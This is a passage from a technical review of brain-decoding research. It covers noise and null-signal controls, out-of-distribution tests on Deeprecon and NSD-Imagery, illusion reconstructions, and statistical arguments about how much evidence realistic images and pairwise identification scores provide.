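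Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison on ZuCo with eight models and found no statistically distinguishable difference between EEG and noise. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) reports that another model, GLIM, also writes fluent sentences from Gaussian noise. It attributes part of GLIM's BLEU score to stock phrases in the texts. Many of the film texts contain "The movie" and many of the biographies "He was", so a model can match some words by always starting the same way. Removing these openings sharply lowered GLIM's score. A survey, *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), warns that other EEG-to-text systems may have the same weakness and recommends routine noise baselines.

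These tests cover only particular models, one dataset and a few scores, so they don't prove that EEG contains no information about language. Zhang, Bao and colleagues suspected that the dataset was partly to blame, because EEG changes a lot from day to day and ZuCo's readers did not reread the same sentences in later sessions. They recorded people silently recalling sentences over eight days, with 4 repetitions of one set of sentences and 16 of another. They then trained models to predict a sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and measured the correlation between the predicted and true embeddings. For real EEG, the correlation was between about 0.09 and 0.17, depending on the model, and they report that it collapsed when noise replaced the recordings.

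This is better evidence of a real signal than anything from ZuCo, though it falls far short of showing that sentences can be read from the brain. The training and test recordings came from different sessions, but the same sentences recur across sessions, so a model could succeed by recognising a sentence from its training data. The researchers also compared recordings directly and found that those from the same person on the same day were the most similar, and that sharing a sentence added little similarity.

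### Removing and amplifying brain regions

Replacing the entire signal can show that the output depends on the brain, but not which part of the brain matters. Mayo and colleagues mapped their bottleneck's weights back onto the cortex and found most of the weight on the periphery of the early visual cortex, even with large bottlenecks. Weights are indirect evidence of a region's influence, because a regression can also give a voxel weight to cancel noise in its neighbours. Removing or changing a region's signal tests its influence more directly.

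*Neurons++* includes three experiments of this kind, carried out with fMRI recordings of people watching video clips. In one, the researchers moved the response to one clip, xⱼ, along the line that joins it to the response to another clip, xᵢ:

x̃ = xⱼ + α(xⱼ − xᵢ)

At α = −0.5, the input lies halfway between the two responses, and at α = 0.5 it lies beyond xⱼ on the far side from xᵢ. The reconstructed frames changed smoothly with α, and negative values made them look more like the other clip. A decoder completely dominated by its prior would have produced the same kind of frame throughout, so the change is evidence against complete dominance. It does not show how much detail comes from the brain, because a decoder that extracted only the proportions of "person" and "landscape" from the activity could produce an equally smooth series. The researchers rescaled every altered response before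 decoding it, and they treat the result as qualitative.

The researchers divided 6,164 voxels into eight functional regions, such as those for faces, places and motion. In the ablation experiment, they set one region's voxels to zero at a time and measured how much this changed the CLIP features predicted by the encoder. To check whether the most influential regions were also the ones that the clip had activated most strongly, they computed a rank correlation between ablation effect and activation across the eight regions for each clip. The correlation averaged 0.63 when both measurements came from the same clip and 0.27 when they paired one clip's ablation effects with another clip's activation.

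Large regions might dominate simply because they contain more voxels. To control for this, the study shuffled the voxels into 1,000 random groupings with the same sizes as the real regions. The gap between matched and mismatched clips was 0.36 with the real regions and averaged 0.06 with the random ones. The matched-mismatched gap was similar in other volunteers and in a second dataset.

These results are less informative than they look, because zeroing a strongly active region changes the input more than zeroing a quiet one. Even a linear decoder with random weights would tend to show larger changes for more active regions. The random groupings don't rule out this explanation. Each random group mixes voxels from everywhere, so the groups have nearly the same average activity and differ too little for a correlation to show up. Running the same test on an untrained encoder would show how much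 of the 0.36 depends on learning. The measurement also covers only the predicted features, not what the diffusion model then adds to the picture.

In the amplification experiment, the decoded images did change with the signal. The researchers set every voxel in the face region or the place region to the same high value, reduced all other voxels to a tenth and decoded the result. They used CLIP to score the output for face and place content. Averaged over 200 samples, boosting the face region raised the face score from 0.665 to 0.997 and lowered the place score by 0.164. Boosting the place region raised the place score from 0.258 to 0.401 and lowered the face score by 0.166. The pattern was the same in three volunteers from the second dataset, but some effects changed direction in two other volunteers from the first dataset.

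So activity in these regions can determine what kind of thing appears. But a region in which every voxel has the same value contains no information about any individual face, and the decoder still produces one. The prior could therefore supply nearly all of the face's details even though the region influences the category. The input is also unlike any real recording, as the paper acknowledges, so the size of the effect may differ for ordinary brain activity.

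### Choosing a null signal

In a null-signal control, researchers run the whole decoder on activity that carries no information about the target and compare the scores with those from the real signal. They can give the decoder a real recording from another trial, shuffle each voxel separately, or feed it random numbers.

| Null signal | What it preserves | What it destroys | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
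| Recording from another trial | Everything about a real recording, including how voxels vary together | The match with the target | The other picture may resemble the target |
| Values shuffled within each voxel | The values each voxel takes over the test set | The match with the target and the relations between voxels | The decoder receives patterns unlike any recording |
| Gaussian noise | At most each voxel's average and variance, if researchers match them | Everything else | The input may be even less familiar |

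Correlations between voxels affect how much the predictions vary. Suppose a translator adds up 100 voxels, each with variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. For real recordings, the sum has a variance of 100 + 9,900 × 0.1 = 1,090. Voxel shuffling removes the correlations and reduces the variance to 100, so the predictions typically lie about three times closer to the average. A decoder given shuffled voxels may therefore score badly partly because its predicted features are unusually close to the average. Gaussian noise has the same effect if its voxels are independent. Using another trial's recording avoids this problem, so it is the cleanest null for a decoder that has already been trained.

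Training the decoder on the null signal as well, as Mayo et al. and Jo et al. did, removes the problem of unfamiliar input. These controls measure how good a score the training set and the generator can produce without brain data. They don't show whether a decoder trained on real recordings uses those recordings, so Jo et al. also tested the EEG-trained models on noise.

In their review of mental imagery, Zhang and colleagues turn the control for a trained decoder into a number. They call it neural dependence and write it as Λ:

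Λ = average score with the real recording − average score with another trial's recording

Both scores compare the output with the same target, and both runs use the same random seeds in the generator. Dividing Λ by the real score minus the chance score normalises it.

Replacing a recording with one of any other picture removes information about both the category and the individual picture, whereas using a different picture from the same category preserves the category information. Suppose a decoder has a pairwise identification score of 90%, where chance is 50%. If its score on the original targets falls to 50% with recordings of arbitrary other pictures, Λ is 40 percentage points and the normalised value is 1. If it falls only to 84% with recordings from the same category, Λ is 6 points and the normalised value is 0.15. The whole above-chance score would then depend on brain activity, but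 only 15% of it would depend on anything more specific than the category. Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that this happens in text-guided decoders, and a control that used only arbitrary other pictures would miss it.

A value near zero may mean that the decoder ignores the differences between recordings or that the score is too coarse to reflect them. A positive within-category value shows that something specific to the trial reaches the output, but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that every visible detail comes from the recording.

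In the NSD-Imagery benchmark, volunteers imagine pictures they have memorised, and a letter on the screen indicates which one to imagine. A decoder trained on imagery recordings could learn to recognise the brain's response to the letter rather than to the imagined picture. Its score would then fall when it received another trial's activity, even if both pictures were in the same category, because that trial had a different letter. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing such decoders on activity recorded while only the letter is present, or assigning the letters to different pictures.

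Neural dependence is still a proposal and has not yet been validated on independent data, but it fits easily into existing evaluations because it requires no new scans. Tests of MIRAGE and other imagery decoders already use a simple version. Human raters see the target and choose between two reconstructions from the same decoder, one made from the matching recording and one from a different recording. The same prior shapes both reconstructions, so realism alone can't favour either one.

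Zhang and colleagues checked ten studies of imagery decoding for a null-signal control. One reported such a control in a form readers could fully check, five did so partially, and four did not. The one complete case was an EEG study that classified imagined objects and did not generate images.

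## How decoders fail on stimuli unlike their training data

In a novel-stimulus control, researchers use real brain recordings, which a null-signal control replaces, but show the volunteer pictures unlike any in the decoder's training set. A plain red square is a good choice because any detail the decoder adds is clearly absent from the picture. If the decoder returns a street with a stop sign, most of that image did not come from the picture.

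When a decoder reconstructs a plain square as a stop sign, the image alone doesn't show which component failed. Researchers can narrow down the cause by running the generator three times for the same picture. The first run, the recovery check, uses the picture's true latent features. If the stop sign appears in this run, either the features don't specify a plain square or the generator can't draw one. The second run uses the closest features within the span of the training pictures' features. If the sign first appears in this run, the training pictures were too limited for a ridge translator to predict the right features. The third run uses the features predicted from brain activity, and any new error comes from the recording or from the way the translator used it.

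These stages can interact, because a generator that reproduces photographs well from their true features, as MindEye2's does, may distort them when the features come from brain activity. Adding random noise about as large as the translator's usual error to the true features shows how well a generator tolerates imperfect input.

### Moving the text-guided decoders to Deeprecon

Shirakawa and colleagues first reran both text-guided methods and iCNN on NSD. Brain-Diffuser recovered most of the layout and content of the test photographs. Takagi and Nishimoto's method recovered the content, though slightly less well than in the original paper, and iCNN recovered the main structures. The researchers then trained all three methods on Deeprecon, using captions from crowd workers for the text features.

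The text-guided methods still produced realistic images on Deeprecon, but these resembled the targets much less. Even for plain geometric shapes, both methods produced realistic images very different from the originals. The iCNN reconstructions remained faithful on both datasets. Shirakawa and colleagues suggest that the text-guided methods may rely more on the training pictures than on the brain activity.

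Deeprecon also differs from NSD in ways unrelated to novelty: it has far fewer training photographs, and it was recorded with a weaker scanner magnet (3 tesla instead of 7). iCNN produced recognisable reconstructions from the same data, so the recordings must contain enough information for that. But a translator for CLIP features might need more examples than one for VGG19 features. A direct control would be to train the text-guided methods on only 1,200 random NSD photographs, the size of Deeprecon's training set, and test them on ordinary NSD test photographs. If the results stayed good, the size of the training set couldn't explain the failure on Deeprecon. The cluster hold-out within NSD already suggests that size isn't the explanation, because accuracy fell there even when the number of training photographs stayed the same.

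The comparison with iCNN is harder to interpret because iCNN differs in its translator, latent features and generator. Its success shows that a decoder can work on Deeprecon's test pictures, but not which of these differences matters. The evidence is also limited to example images from one volunteer per dataset, judged by eye. That is enough to see that a shape has turned into something else, but not to measure how much worse the reconstructions of natural photographs became.

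### What the generator does with correct features

The recovery check bypasses the recordings and the translator by giving each method the true features. Both text-guided methods produced images with the right kind of content but a different appearance, while iCNN's images closely resembled the originals. Shirakawa and colleagues then tested Brain-Diffuser's three sets of features separately. The VDVAE features produced an image very similar to the original, but the CLIP text features and CLIP image features, passed through the diffusion model, produced images that differed substantially from it.

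Even a perfect translator would not make Brain-Diffuser's reconstructions faithful. Brain-Diffuser's first stage can preserve a picture's appearance, but the diffusion stage then destroys much of that appearance and rebuilds the image from CLIP features.

On ordinary photographs, the translator and the recordings still seem to cause the larger loss. According to Mayo and colleagues, Brain-Diffuser's pixel correlation has a ceiling of about 0.70 when it uses true features. Ozcelik and VanRullen reported 0.305 with features predicted from the first volunteer's brain activity. By this rough comparison, the generator and features account for the drop from 1 to 0.70, and imperfect translation accounts for the further drop to about 0.3. The ceiling may be lower for pictures of a kind that was rare in the diffusion model's training data.

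CLIP's text and image features probably fail for different reasons. A caption such as "a giraffe beside a tree" fits many photographs, so no generator could recover a particular photograph from it. CLIP's image features are computed from the photograph itself and may retain much more of it. Scotti and colleagues obtained their near-copies from such features, though they used a larger version of CLIP and trained a generator for the purpose. Brain-Diffuser's poor results with image features may therefore be partly due to Versatile Diffusion.

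The generator might produce a realistic but wrong picture of a square even from perfectly decoded features, so the Deeprecon result doesn't prove that the decoder failed to use brain activity. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to run the recovery check on the square itself.

### Weak and strong priors on the same features

Shirakawa and colleagues also compared generators on the same features. They took a picture's true features from one layer of VGG19 at a time and searched for an image that would produce them, using three methods with increasingly strong priors.

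| Method | What the search adjusts | Source of the prior | Deepest of 19 layers with reasonable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel optimisation | The pixels | A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels | About the 11th |
| Deep Image Prior | The weights and input of an untrained network that outputs an image | The network's structure | 13th |
| Pretrained generator | The input of a network with fixed weights | Training on natural images | 15th |

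Recovery from the 11th layer is possible because many overlapping units can together preserve fine detail, even though each unit in such a late layer responds to a large part of the picture. Suppose that three pixels have the values 2, 3 and 4, and that three units each add up a different pair, giving 5, 7 and 6. Only one set of pixel values fits all three sums.

If only the first sum remains, any two values that add up to 5 will fit, and the prior determines which pair the decoder returns. A prior that favours similar neighbouring pixels gives 2.5 and 2.5, which is close to the true 2 and 3. If the true values were 5 and 0, as at a sharp edge, the decoder would still return 2.5 and 2.5 and be badly wrong.

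A strong prior can therefore extend recovery to deeper layers by filling in information those layers have lost, which works best for typical pictures. A generator that passes the recovery check on photographs may still fail on an image of a square. Shirakawa and colleagues judged these results by eye on three sample images.

The results suggest that a decoder built on intermediate layers can rely less on a prior, but they don't show that brain activity can predict those layers.

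### Bars, crosses and imagined pictures

*NSD-Imagery* (Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues, 2025) tests decoders trained on NSD with simpler pictures and with imagined ones. It uses an extra scanning session with the eight NSD volunteers, who memorised a letter for each of 18 targets: six simple shapes (four black bars at different angles and two crosses, on grey), six complex pictures (five NSD test photographs and a painting), and six concepts such as "banana" or "stripes". In some runs they saw the target together with its letter. In others they saw only the letter and had three seconds to imagine the target. A third kind of run tested attention, and Kneeland and colleagues advise against using it to evaluate reconstructions. Each volunteer completed 576 trials, including 8 repetitions of each seen target and 16 of each imagined one.

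Kneeland and colleagues ran five decoders on recordings from the four volunteers who had completed NSD, generating ten images per target. For a given target, about 500 online raters had to choose between its reconstruction and that of a different target of the same type. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Concepts have no seen condition because the volunteers saw a different photograph on each trial.

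| | Simple, seen | Complex, seen | Simple, imagined | Complex, imagined | Concepts, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye | 79.3 | 89.3 | 71.0 | 82.3 | 65.7 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8 | 88.5 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 71.0 |
| iCNN | 75.9 | 73.2 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| MindEye2 | 75.5 | 90.6 | 50.2 | 64.8 | 55.7 |
| Takagi and Nishimoto (with decoded captions) | 49.0 | 50.2 | 57.3 | 48.3 | 53.1 |

When volunteers saw simple shapes, the reconstructions tended to have the correct orientation but contained nonsensical objects and details. Kneeland and colleagues say this softens the criticism by Shirakawa and colleagues. The two findings are compatible if we consider each feature separately. The raters chose between reconstructions of different bars and crosses, so their success shows that the bar's orientation reached the output. The prior could still have supplied everything else in the image.

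This success did not show up in an automated test using Inception V3 features, where Brain-Diffuser's identification score on the seen shapes was 38.3%, well below chance. The wrong answers in that test came from all eleven other pictures, including the complex ones, so the reconstruction of a different picture often scored as more similar to the bar than its own reconstruction did. The raters only had to compare reconstructions of simple shapes.

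The processing of the recordings may have contributed to the nonsensical content. Kneeland and colleagues rescaled each voxel within each run, subtracting its average, and all six targets in a run were of the same type. Any feature the six simple shapes shared, such as a plain grey background, would shift a voxel's value throughout the run, and the subtraction would remove most of that shift. The decoder would then receive information about the angle of a bar but very little indicating that the rest of the picture was empty. Testing the shapes in runs mixed with photographs would show how much the subtraction matters.

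Takagi and Nishimoto's method failed for a different reason. It performed at chance even on the complex pictures that volunteers saw, although five of the six came from NSD's test set. Kneeland and colleagues measured a pixel correlation of 0.246 for this method on NSD's original recordings, compared with −0.013 for the seen pictures in the new session. Unfamiliar pictures can't explain that drop. The new session had a different task and number of repetitions, and responses can drift between sessions for many other reasons. This method also used a different selection of brain regions from the other four.

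Kneeland and colleagues found that reconstructions of complex pictures that volunteers imagined did about as well as reconstructions of simple shapes that they saw, and sometimes better. They conclude that similarity to the training data currently limits decoders more than a picture's complexity does. But the complex pictures also differed more from one another, so part of their advantage may come from raters having an easier choice. A rater can tell food from water sports even if the decoder gets only the category right, whereas two bars may differ only in angle.

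### Which decoders carry over to imagery

The decoders' scores fell by very different amounts with the weaker signal from imagined pictures. On complex pictures, MindEye2 fell from the best score, 90.6%, to 64.8%, while Brain-Diffuser fell only from 88.5% to 82.7%. The targets and volunteers were the same, so the difference must come from how each decoder handles the new kind of signal.

Kneeland and colleagues suggest that Brain-Diffuser benefits from its simple ridge regressions and its combination of image and text features, and that MindEye2's very large set of CLIP image features breaks down when the signal is weak. The ranking only partly supports this explanation. MindEye uses a deep neural network, yet it scored 73.0% overall on imagery, almost the same as Brain-Diffuser's 74.0%. iCNN scored 66.2%, although Kneeland and colleagues replaced its usual sparse translator with ridge regression.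 A decoder can therefore score well without a linear translator, and using one doesn't guarantee a good score. In a separate test on one volunteer, however, the decoders with ridge regression improved more consistently on imagery with more training data.

*MIRAGE* provides more direct evidence, because it changes one part of a decoder at a time. Like the other decoders, MIRAGE trains only on what NSD's volunteers saw. Ridge regressions predict VDVAE features, CLIP text features and a fairly small set of image features from brain activity. A filter strengthens the structure of the VDVAE image. The filtered image and the other features then guide a diffusion model called Stable Cascade, which generates 16 candidates. MIRAGE keeps the candidate whose CLIP features best match those decoded from the brain. This choice doesn't use the target, so it can't leak information about the target into the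 result, unlike the best-of-five selection in Takagi and Nishimoto's first study.

Raters correctly identified 78.3% of MIRAGE's imagery reconstructions (73.9% for simple shapes, 83.2% for complex pictures and 77.7% for concepts). In the tests, ridge regression did better than the MindEye networks, and guiding the generator with only image features or only text features lowered the scores. A later workshop abstract on MIRAGE reports that imagery decoding worked best with relatively low-dimensional image features.

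These experiments are good evidence for using simple translators when the signal is weak, but they don't show that the same design is best for unfamiliar pictures in general. The gain over Brain-Diffuser on complex pictures was only half a percentage point, and a decoder can identify those pictures by category. The gain of nearly six points on simple shapes is more informative because it requires reconstructions to preserve some of the layout. MIRAGE also built on the earlier NSD-Imagery results and was tested on the same 18 targets, so a new set of imagined pictures would be a stronger test.

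### Predicting responses to synthetic images

Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025) describe NSD-synthetic in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*. They recorded the eight NSD volunteers' responses to 284 images, including noise, spiral gratings, coloured patterns, single words and altered scenes. The dataset contains no mental imagery, and they used it to test encoding models, not reconstructions.

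The signal was strong. If s is the ratio of the signal's standard deviation to that of the noise, the signal's share of the variance in a single trial is

s² / (1 + s²)

In and around the visual cortex, s ranged from about 0.75 to 2, so the picture accounted for 36% to 80% of the variance. The responses clustered separately from NSD's, whereas responses from two ordinary NSD sessions overlapped. Normal variation between sessions is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although the new session's different tasks and timing could have contributed.

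Gifford and colleagues trained linear models on NSD to predict the response at each point of the cortex from the features of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They divided each model's explained variance by the most any model could explain, given the noise. The models did worse on the synthetic images than on new NSD photographs, in both early and later visual areas. The cause must lie in what the models had learned, because the measure already accounts for noise.

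The synthetic images also revealed differences between models that did not appear with ordinary test photographs. On NSD, models based on AlexNet predicted early visual areas better, while models based on a vision transformer, a newer network, predicted later areas better. The differences were at most 10 percentage points of explained variance. On the synthetic images, the transformer-based models were better in both early and later areas, by up to 25 points.

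Kim and colleagues' repair, which relied on an encoding model, worked for kinds of natural photograph missing from the training data. It may work less well for gratings or plain shapes if encoding models predict responses to those images poorly. NSD-synthetic could also be used to test reconstructions directly, but Gifford and colleagues consider it best suited to models of the early visual areas, because most of its images mainly drive those areas.

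### Reconstructing visual illusions

A decoder trained on photographs can sometimes reconstruct something that neither its training pictures nor the test picture contained. Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity*, trained decoders on seven volunteers' responses to 3,200 natural images, using latent features from a network trained to recognise objects. They then showed the volunteers patterns that produce illusions.

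In one pattern, two sets of parallel lines meet, offset by half the spacing between lines, and people see an additional line at the boundary. Cheng and colleagues found the main orientation of each reconstruction by measuring how much the total brightness changed between parallel strips at each angle. When the illusory line was at right angles to the real ones, the main orientation was closer to the illusory line than to the real ones in 61.1% of reconstructions.

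That figure is weak evidence by itself, because random orientations would give 50%. The distribution and the controls are more convincing. Orientations clustered around the illusory and the real lines. When Cheng and colleagues ran the generator on the pattern's true features, with noise added to match the decoded ones, almost none of the reconstructions were closer to the illusory orientation. The feature network and the generator therefore didn't create the line on their own, and generator noise can't explain it. In every volunteer, the illusory orientation was also more common where people see the line than elsewhere in the image. It became less common when the pattern had only three real lines, which weakens the illusion.

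The second illusion was neon colour spreading, in which colour seems to spread from coloured lines or wedges into the space between them. For all seven volunteers, reconstructions from the whole visual cortex showed more red in the illusory area when they viewed coloured lines than when they viewed a control pattern that suppressed the effect. With coloured wedges, the difference was significant for only three of six volunteers.

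The training photographs contained plenty of lines and red surfaces, so the decoder only had to combine familiar features in a new way, based on the brain activity. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that test pictures can belong to new categories if the training pictures vary enough in the features that matter. The results had flaws, including poor reconstruction of the outer parts of the patterns.

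The study also compared two generators trained on the same pictures. Before collecting the data, Cheng and colleagues chose a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. They later tried a diffusion model. Reconstructions from both showed the illusory lines and colours, but the diffusion model also added parts that looked like flowers and other natural objects. Because the training images were identical, these additions must reflect how the diffusion model learned from or used those images.

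### Matching failures to components

Several of these failures look alike in the finished image, so the table pairs each with the comparison that helps to locate it.

| Failure | Component it points to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The image is wrong even with true features | Latent features or generator | Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features |
| True features work, but the closest features in the training span don't | Range of the training pictures | Ridge regression on Deeprecon |
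| The closest features in the span work, but predicted ones don't | Translator or recording | A weak signal, or a penalty that is too strong |
| Familiar pictures fail in a new session | Translator's tolerance of changes in the recordings | Takagi and Nishimoto's method on NSD-Imagery |
| Seen pictures work, but the same pictures fail when imagined | Translator's tolerance of a weaker signal, or generator's tolerance of imprecise features | MindEye2 on NSD-Imagery |
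| One generator adds objects that another doesn't, given the same features | Generator's prior | Flower-like parts in Cheng and colleagues' diffusion images |

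## How much evidence a realistic image or a high score provides

People often take a sharp, lifelike image as a sign that the decoding worked. Shirakawa and colleagues trace this inference to the beliefs that a realistic image is hard to produce from brain activity and that a decoder would produce one if it captured what the volunteer saw. If both are true, most realistic images come from successful decoding.

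Diffusion models have made the first belief false. To see how much this matters, let T mean that a reconstruction truthfully reflects what the volunteer saw, and R that it looks realistic. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(T | R) = Pr(R | T) Pr(T) / [Pr(R | T) Pr(T) + Pr(R | not T) Pr(not T)]

Suppose one reconstruction in ten is truthful, and 95% of truthful reconstructions look realistic. If only 1% of untruthful ones look realistic, then 91% of realistic images are truthful. If 90% of untruthful ones look realistic, the figure is 10.5%, barely above the initial 10%.

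Shirakawa and colleagues accept that better generators may also make truthful reconstructions more realistic. This barely strengthens the inference from realism to truthfulness. In the second case, if the chance that a truthful reconstruction looks realistic rises from 95% to 100%, the chance that a realistic reconstruction is truthful rises only from 10.5% to 11%.

They still see a use for images generated from decoded text features, but would call them visualisations of decoded meaning, not reconstructions. A picture of a giraffe can illustrate that the decoder recovered the idea of a giraffe, as long as nobody treats its pose or background as a finding.

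### The likelihood ratio of a convincing output

In *Phantom Evidence*, from July 2026, Kamitani and Shirakawa extend the argument to any test that an output might pass. They write C for the event that an output is convincing under the chosen test. Bayes' rule then takes the form

odds of T after seeing C = odds of T before × Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the output provides no evidence, however impressive it looks. For brain decoding, T is the strict claim that the reconstruction's content carries information about the target from this particular brain activity and does not come merely from the prior or from a category.

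A decoder that recovers the target usually passes a lenient test, so the numerator is close to 1 and the ratio depends mostly on the denominator. Researchers therefore need to know how often a decoder that did not recover the target would produce an equally convincing output.

Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this with two tests of the same reconstruction. The first test is whether it looks realistic. They suppose that a genuine reconstruction passes with probability 0.95 and a spurious one with probability 0.90, a ratio of about 1.06. The second test is to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates. They suppose that a genuine reconstruction succeeds with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.01, a ratio of 90. That would raise the probability that the reconstruction is genuine from 10% to 91%.

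These probabilities are invented for illustration. The experiment with shuffled voxels suggests that the true denominator for realism is high, but it did not provide a pass rate. The 0.01 is optimistic, because it is correct only if a spurious reconstruction does no better than a random guess. A decoder that recovered only the category could do much better if the other 99 candidates came from many categories.

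### Why later processing adds no evidence

The data-processing inequality applies to the viewer's judgement as well as to the reconstruction:

I(T; recording) ≥ I(T; reconstruction) ≥ I(T; judgement)

where I is mutual information. A sharper generator or a higher resolution therefore adds no evidence, and neither does a language model that grades reconstructions for plausibility, if it sees only the reconstructions. A better translator can raise the second quantity, for instance by avoiding output dimension collapse, but never above the first.

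Trying many settings and showing the most realistic result adds no information about the target, unlike best-of-five selection, which uses the target to choose. But showing only the most realistic result makes a convincing one more likely when the decoder has failed, so that result is weaker evidence.

Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap between apparent and actual evidence "phantom evidence". Suppose a viewer thinks of a reconstruction as one hit among a million possible images, and a genuine reconstruction is convincing 90% of the time. The viewer then behaves as if the likelihood ratio were 0.9 × 1,000,000, or 900,000. But if the generator produces so few kinds of image that one output in 50 would be convincing without any information about the target, the ratio is 0.9/0.02, or 45.

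If the researchers also try 20 independent analyses and present the best, the probability of at least one convincing output without the target is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the ratio falls to 2.7. With 35 analyses, that probability exceeds 50%. A higher resolution makes the million larger but doesn't change the other numbers, so it increases only the apparent evidence.

A gallery of good examples also provides less evidence than its size suggests, because the examples share a decoder and its biases. In a simple model where every pair of results has correlation ρ, n results are worth

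n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 results are worth about nine and 1,000 are worth about ten.

The size of the phantom evidence depends on the figure of one million, which describes a viewer's impression and can't be measured in the decoder. Kamitani and Shirakawa concede this, and say that the quantity makes sense only relative to a stated baseline. They also concede that a careful researcher avoids the viewer's mistake by measuring chance performance by permutation. Their mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference, and their practical proposal is to measure Pr(C | not T) with a null-signal control that goes through the whole procedure, including any selection of outputs.

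### What pairwise identification measures

Pairwise identification is a better test than realism because it compares the output with the target. However, the competing picture is usually a random one from the test set, so a decoder can often pass by getting only the target's category right. Shirakawa and colleagues calculated how much this can raise the score.

Suppose that n test pictures fall into k equal categories, and that the decoder recovers nothing beyond the category. For any target, n/k − 1 of the other n − 1 pictures share its category. In a large test set, this is a fraction of about 1/k. Against these pictures the output wins half the time, by chance. Against the rest it wins with probability q, which measures how well the decoder separates categories. The expected score is

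0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q

| Categories in the test set | Score if q = 0.8 | Score if q = 0.9 | Score if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| 10 | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 40 | 79.25% | 89% | 98.75% |

With 40 categories, roughly the number that Shirakawa and colleagues saw in NSD, a decoder that always gets the category right scores 98.75%. Knowing everything that distinguishes one photograph from others of its kind, such as the pose of the giraffe or the position of the trees, could add only 1.25 percentage points.

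With 40 categories, the formula gives Brain-Diffuser's score of 87.8% for the first NSD volunteer when q is about 0.89. A decoder that recovered only the category, and sometimes got it wrong, could therefore have achieved that score. MindEye2's 95.4% corresponds to a q of about 0.97. MindEye2 does recover more than the category, but the evidence for this is its retrieval among 300 photographs, not this score.

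The formula assumes that all categories are the same size. If they aren't, 1/k should be replaced by the probability that two random test pictures share a category. If half the pictures belonged to one category and the other half were spread evenly over 39, this probability would be about 26%, and a perfect classifier would score only 87%. So 98.75% is the highest score a category-only decoder could reach on an evenly divided test set, and the limit for NSD may be lower.

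The formula also helps explain why predictions for held-out categories often beat chance in pairwise identification, although the translator almost never placed them in the right cluster. A prediction only has to be closer to its target than to a random alternative, so it can succeed even when dozens of wrong categories are closer to it than the target is.

A pairwise score still provides some evidence. A single success has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, because guessing succeeds half the time, but ratios multiply over independent trials. Ten successes in a row give a ratio of 1,024 for a decoder that always succeeds over one that guesses. This is strong evidence that the decoder recovers something, but it doesn't distinguish the decoder from one that recovers only the category, which would probably have produced the same ten successes.

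### Scoring an image with the features used to build it

A score can also be high because the researchers measure similarity in the same feature space that the decoder used to build the image. Shirakawa and colleagues showed this in 2025 when they reanalyzed Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima's study of imagined pictures.

The 2024 study used recordings from Shen and colleagues' three volunteers, who had imagined 25 pictures, ten of them natural images. Koide-Majima and her co-authors extended iCNN by adding CLIP image features to the usual VGG19 features. They also added a random sampling step, which they described as Bayesian. Their *FAQ (English)* reports that the new reconstructions identified the right natural image in 75.3% of pairwise comparisons. Reconstructions from the older iCNN method did so in 50.3%, almost exactly chance.

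In their reanalysis, Shirakawa and co-authors ran the published code using only the decoded CLIP features, without VGG19. The resulting images looked substantially different from the targets. Pairwise identification accuracy was still about 75% when they measured similarity with CLIP features, but near chance when they used pixel correlation.

Call the target's true CLIP features y, the features decoded from brain activity ŷ, and the features of the finished image Φ(v). The optimisation adjusts v to bring Φ(v) close to ŷ. If it works, a CLIP-based score, which compares Φ(v) with y, is almost the same as a comparison of ŷ with y, so it measures how well the translator predicted the features. Any image with those features would get much the same score, whether or not a person would see a resemblance.

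So the 75% does suggest that the translator recovered something about the imagined pictures. It needn't have been much. With only ten natural images, a decoder that could tell five of them from the other five, and nothing more, would score 78%. (This is slightly above the 75% in the table because a picture is never compared with itself, which matters in a small test set.)

Pixel correlation is a strict alternative, because a good likeness can score poorly if it is slightly shifted, and an imagined picture may have no exact position. The near-chance result therefore doesn't prove that the images bore no resemblance to their targets, and the critics also rely on visual inspection. A fairer check would add human raters or a perceptual measure that the decoder had not optimised.

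The same problem affects the comparison with iCNN. According to *FAQ (English)*, the researchers tried to be fair by scoring each method with the similarity measure that method was based on. This avoids judging iCNN by features it wasn't designed to match, but it also means that 75.3% and 50.3% come from different measures. Part of the 25-point gap could therefore come from the measures rather than the images.

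The 2024 study also reported the Inception Score, which is higher when a set of images looks natural and varied. Its calculation doesn't use the targets, so a decoder could score very well by producing such images without using brain activity.

### Selected examples and the sampling step

In their reanalysis, the critics also dispute how representative the published images were. The main figures showed reconstructions from the second of three volunteers, while the noticeably poorer results from the other two were in the supplement. When the critics ran the code on targets the paper had not shown, the images were poorer even for the second volunteer.

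The method contains several sources of randomness, so repeated runs on the same recording gave visibly different images. The critics could not consistently reproduce the quality of the featured examples. They raise the possibility that the authors chose the best of several runs, but have no direct evidence of this. They could not compare their results exactly with the published images because the released code did not fix its random seeds and they could not fully control the randomness.

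Their evidence about the sampling step is stronger. The technique, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to each update of the generator's input z:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + (ε/2) ∇ log p(zₜ | ŷ) + noise

Here ε is the step size, and the gradient term moves z towards values that fit the decoded features. With suitable settings and enough steps, the successive values of z are samples from the posterior distribution. These samples would show which parts of an image the decoded features determine and which parts vary freely.

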